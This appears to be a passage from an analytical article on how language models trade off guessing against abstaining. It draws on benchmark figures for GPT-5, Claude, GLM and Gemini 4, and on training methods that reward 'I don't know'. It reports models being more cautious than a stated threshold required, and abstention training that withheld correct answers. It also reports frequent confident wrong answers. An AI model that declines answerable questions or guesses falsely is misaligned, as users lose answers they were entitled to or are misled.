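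They also tested what drove these decisions by recording GPT-4o's confidence when it had to answer, then using that figure to predict when it would abstain. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, the availability of related text, or the question's wording. The confidence rating GPT-4o gave in words also helped to predict its abstentions, though it was a poorer guide to whether the answer was right.

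GPT-4o applied its threshold of about 77% loosely. According to the fitted curve, it abstained about 27% of the time at 97% confidence and answered about 27% of the time at 57%. Such a model could improve without knowing more or getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If it answered the questions it was confident about and declined the rest, it could give fewer wrong answers and keep more of its right ones.

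Another experiment prompted each model to judge its confidence silently and answer only if it was above a stated threshold. Raising the threshold made GPT-4o abstain more and its remaining answers more accurate. But GPT-4o was much more cautious than the instruction required. When its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time at a stated threshold of 46%.

The models also gave different weight to their own confidence. One extra point of confidence offset 1.8 points of the stated threshold for GPT-4o, 1.05 for a DeepSeek model and 0.66 for Gemma. A value of 1 would mean that the model weighted the two equally. A user who asks for 90% confidence therefore can't expect 90% of the answers to be right, or two models to apply the threshold in the same way.

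Prompts seem mainly to change how often models answer and to do little to help them spot mistakes, since the Refusal Index barely changed across the prompts Pan and colleagues tried.

### Thinking for longer

Many models let users choose how much the model thinks before it answers. More thinking also affects guessing, increasing it in some cases and reducing it in others. The table, calculated from the March results, shows three OpenAI models at different effort levels on AA-Omniscience.

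| Model and effort | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Guessing rate on missed questions | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 28 | 62 | 86% | 69% |
| GPT-5, low | 37 | 47 | 76% | 56% |
| GPT-5, medium | 39 | 49 | 80% | 56% |
| GPT-5, high | 41 | 49 | 82% | 55% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 18 | 72 | 88% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 22 | 33 | 42% | 60% |
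| GPT-5 mini, high | 24 | 41 | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2, no thinking | 29 | 43 | 61% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 38 | 38 | 61% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 44 | 45 | 80% | 51% |

With a little thinking, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini both answered more questions correctly and guessed less. Beyond that, more effort raised both accuracy and guessing. From medium to high effort, GPT-5 mini gave about 2 more right answers per hundred questions and 8 more wrong ones, as we'd expect if it had mostly lowered its threshold for answering. From medium to extra high effort, GPT-5.2 gave 6 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones, a much better ratio, so it was probably also recalling more.

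One possible explanation is that a model that thinks longer is more likely to find a plausible answer and to treat that effort as evidence that the answer is correct. The scores alone can't confirm this.

Anthropic's models usually guess less with thinking turned on. The March results include seven Claude models both with and without thinking. Thinking lowered the guessing rate of six of them by between 3 and 20 points, and raised Claude 4.5 Haiku's by less than 2. On average across the seven, guessing fell by 11 points and accuracy rose by about 2.

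Comparing two of these models with thinking on and off comes close to a test in which only guessing changes. Claude 4 Sonnet answered 22% of the questions correctly in both modes, but thinking cut its wrong answers from 32 to 22 per hundred questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 28% correctly in both modes, and its wrong answers fell from 38 to 28. Thinking may still have helped the models recall some extra facts while leading them to withhold a similar number of right answers. Even with thinking on, about half the answers each model gave were wrong, compared with 57–59% with it off.

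Thinking had the opposite effect on GLM-4.6. Its accuracy rose from 21% to 27%, but its guessing rate rose from 66% to 95%, so it gave 17 more wrong answers per hundred questions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b also guessed more with more thinking, on 78% of missed questions at low effort and 91% at high effort. How a developer trains a model to use its thinking time seems to affect guessing more than the amount of thinking does.

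### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Training can make a model cautious without users having to ask. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns *r*. The model then scores best on average if it answers only when its chance of being right is above *r*, so an abstention reward of 0.3 sets the answering threshold at 30%. A penalty for wrong answers also sets a threshold, through the break-even rule.

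Some rewards set the threshold less directly. *REIN*, the method from Huang and colleagues, rewards "I don't know" when none of the model's sampled attempts at a question is right. Suppose there are eight attempts and a justified abstention earns as much as a right answer. Abstaining would then earn the reward with probability (1 − *c*)⁸, where *c* is the model's chance of success on each attempt. Answering would earn more on average whenever *c* is above about 19%. A threshold this low may help explain why the *REIN* models still answered most questions.

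The method in *To Answer or to Abstain* had a clearer drawback. Adding unanswerable training questions cut the model's error rate on the questions it answered from 53% to 35%, but about three in ten of the new refusals replaced right answers. The bell-curve calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.73 from the scores before and after the change, so a threshold change combined with a mediocre ability to sort right answers from wrong ones could account for the whole result.

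*KARL*, by contrast, probably did more than raise its models' threshold for answering, because the models hallucinated less and also became slightly more accurate. A stricter threshold cannot add right answers, so the models must also have become better at recalling facts or at choosing which questions to answer.

Other methods try to give the model a better signal of its own uncertainty. Kumaran and colleagues describe two. Tjandra and colleagues measure how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, and use that measure in fine-tuning to teach the model when to abstain. Self-REF, by Chuang and colleagues, trains a model to produce special tokens that express its confidence.

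A developer can also get a better signal of whether an answer is right by using more computation, without any training. Kalai and colleagues tested an answer-twice check, and GPT-5's results with it imply an AUROC of about 0.86. That is high enough to make the check worthwhile even when the penalty for a wrong answer is much smaller than the reward for a right one.

### Is Gemini 4 stricter, or better at spotting its mistakes?

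Gemini 4's low guessing rates could come from a higher threshold, better sorting or both. The published scores fit several explanations.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon an accuracy of 50% and a guessing rate of 15% on the original AA-Omniscience questions. Per hundred questions, that is about 5 fewer right answers and 15 fewer wrong ones than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The step from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro avoided about 27 wrong answers for each right one lost, while this step avoided only about three. We'd expect that decline if Google had twice raised the confidence threshold for answering, because a model first drops the answers it is least sure of and then starts to drop better ones. Withholding Gemini 3 Pro's least confident answers would reproduce the scores of both later models if its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.93.

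Another explanation fits Argon's scores equally well. On the same questions, GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63%, a guessing rate of 51% and a net score of 43, compared with a net score of 42 for Argon. A hypothetical model with an AUROC of 0.84 that would get about 67% of the questions right if it answered all of them could match either model. It would score about the same as Astra if it answered even when its confidence was low, and about the same as Argon if it answered only when its confidence was high. If Argon were such a model, it would know much more than Gemini 3 Pro but be worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

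*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Carbon gives 10 more right answers than Argon per hundred questions on version 1.1, and only 2 or 3 more wrong ones. Carbon may well have learned more facts, but a single model that could answer about 70% of the questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.92, would also match both sets of scores if it lowered its confidence threshold for answering.

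The change of test complicates comparisons with earlier models. Argon's guessing rate was 15% on the original questions and 4% on version 1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis says it removed saturated questions, but removing only questions that Argon answered correctly would have left its guessing rate the same. The removed half must have contained most of Argon's wrong answers, unless the model or its settings also changed between the tests. Faulty reference answers could explain this. They would account for a larger share of the apparent errors of a model that makes very few, so small differences between guessing rates this low may reflect flaws in the questions more than differences between the models.

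Comparing Carbon with a less cautious model gives a rough idea of how well it might separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 gives about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per hundred questions. To match Carbon by withholding answers, it would have to drop about 13 of the wrong answers and only about 7 of the right ones. This would take an AUROC of about 0.90 on the answers it currently gives, which already exclude many of the questions it is least sure about. Most of the recent AUROC results for other models were well below that, though on different tests.

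The most useful missing evidence is what Carbon would say if it had to answer the questions it declines. It gives neither a right nor a wrong answer to about 37 questions in every hundred. Here is what three possible results would imply, using the same bell-curve assumption and treating all 37 as declined:

| Right answers if forced to answer the other 37 | Total right answers | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|
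| 2 | 60 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 70 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 83 | 0.79 |

In the first case, Carbon would be almost perfect at recognising its mistakes. In the last, it would be only ordinary at sorting its right answers from its wrong ones, and it would make few errors because it knows a great deal and withholds much of it. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon on the same questions, also with no option to abstain, would show whether Google's models had learned more, become better at sorting their answers, or only become stricter. Testing each model at several stated penalties for wrong answers would trace its curve without the bell-curve assumption.
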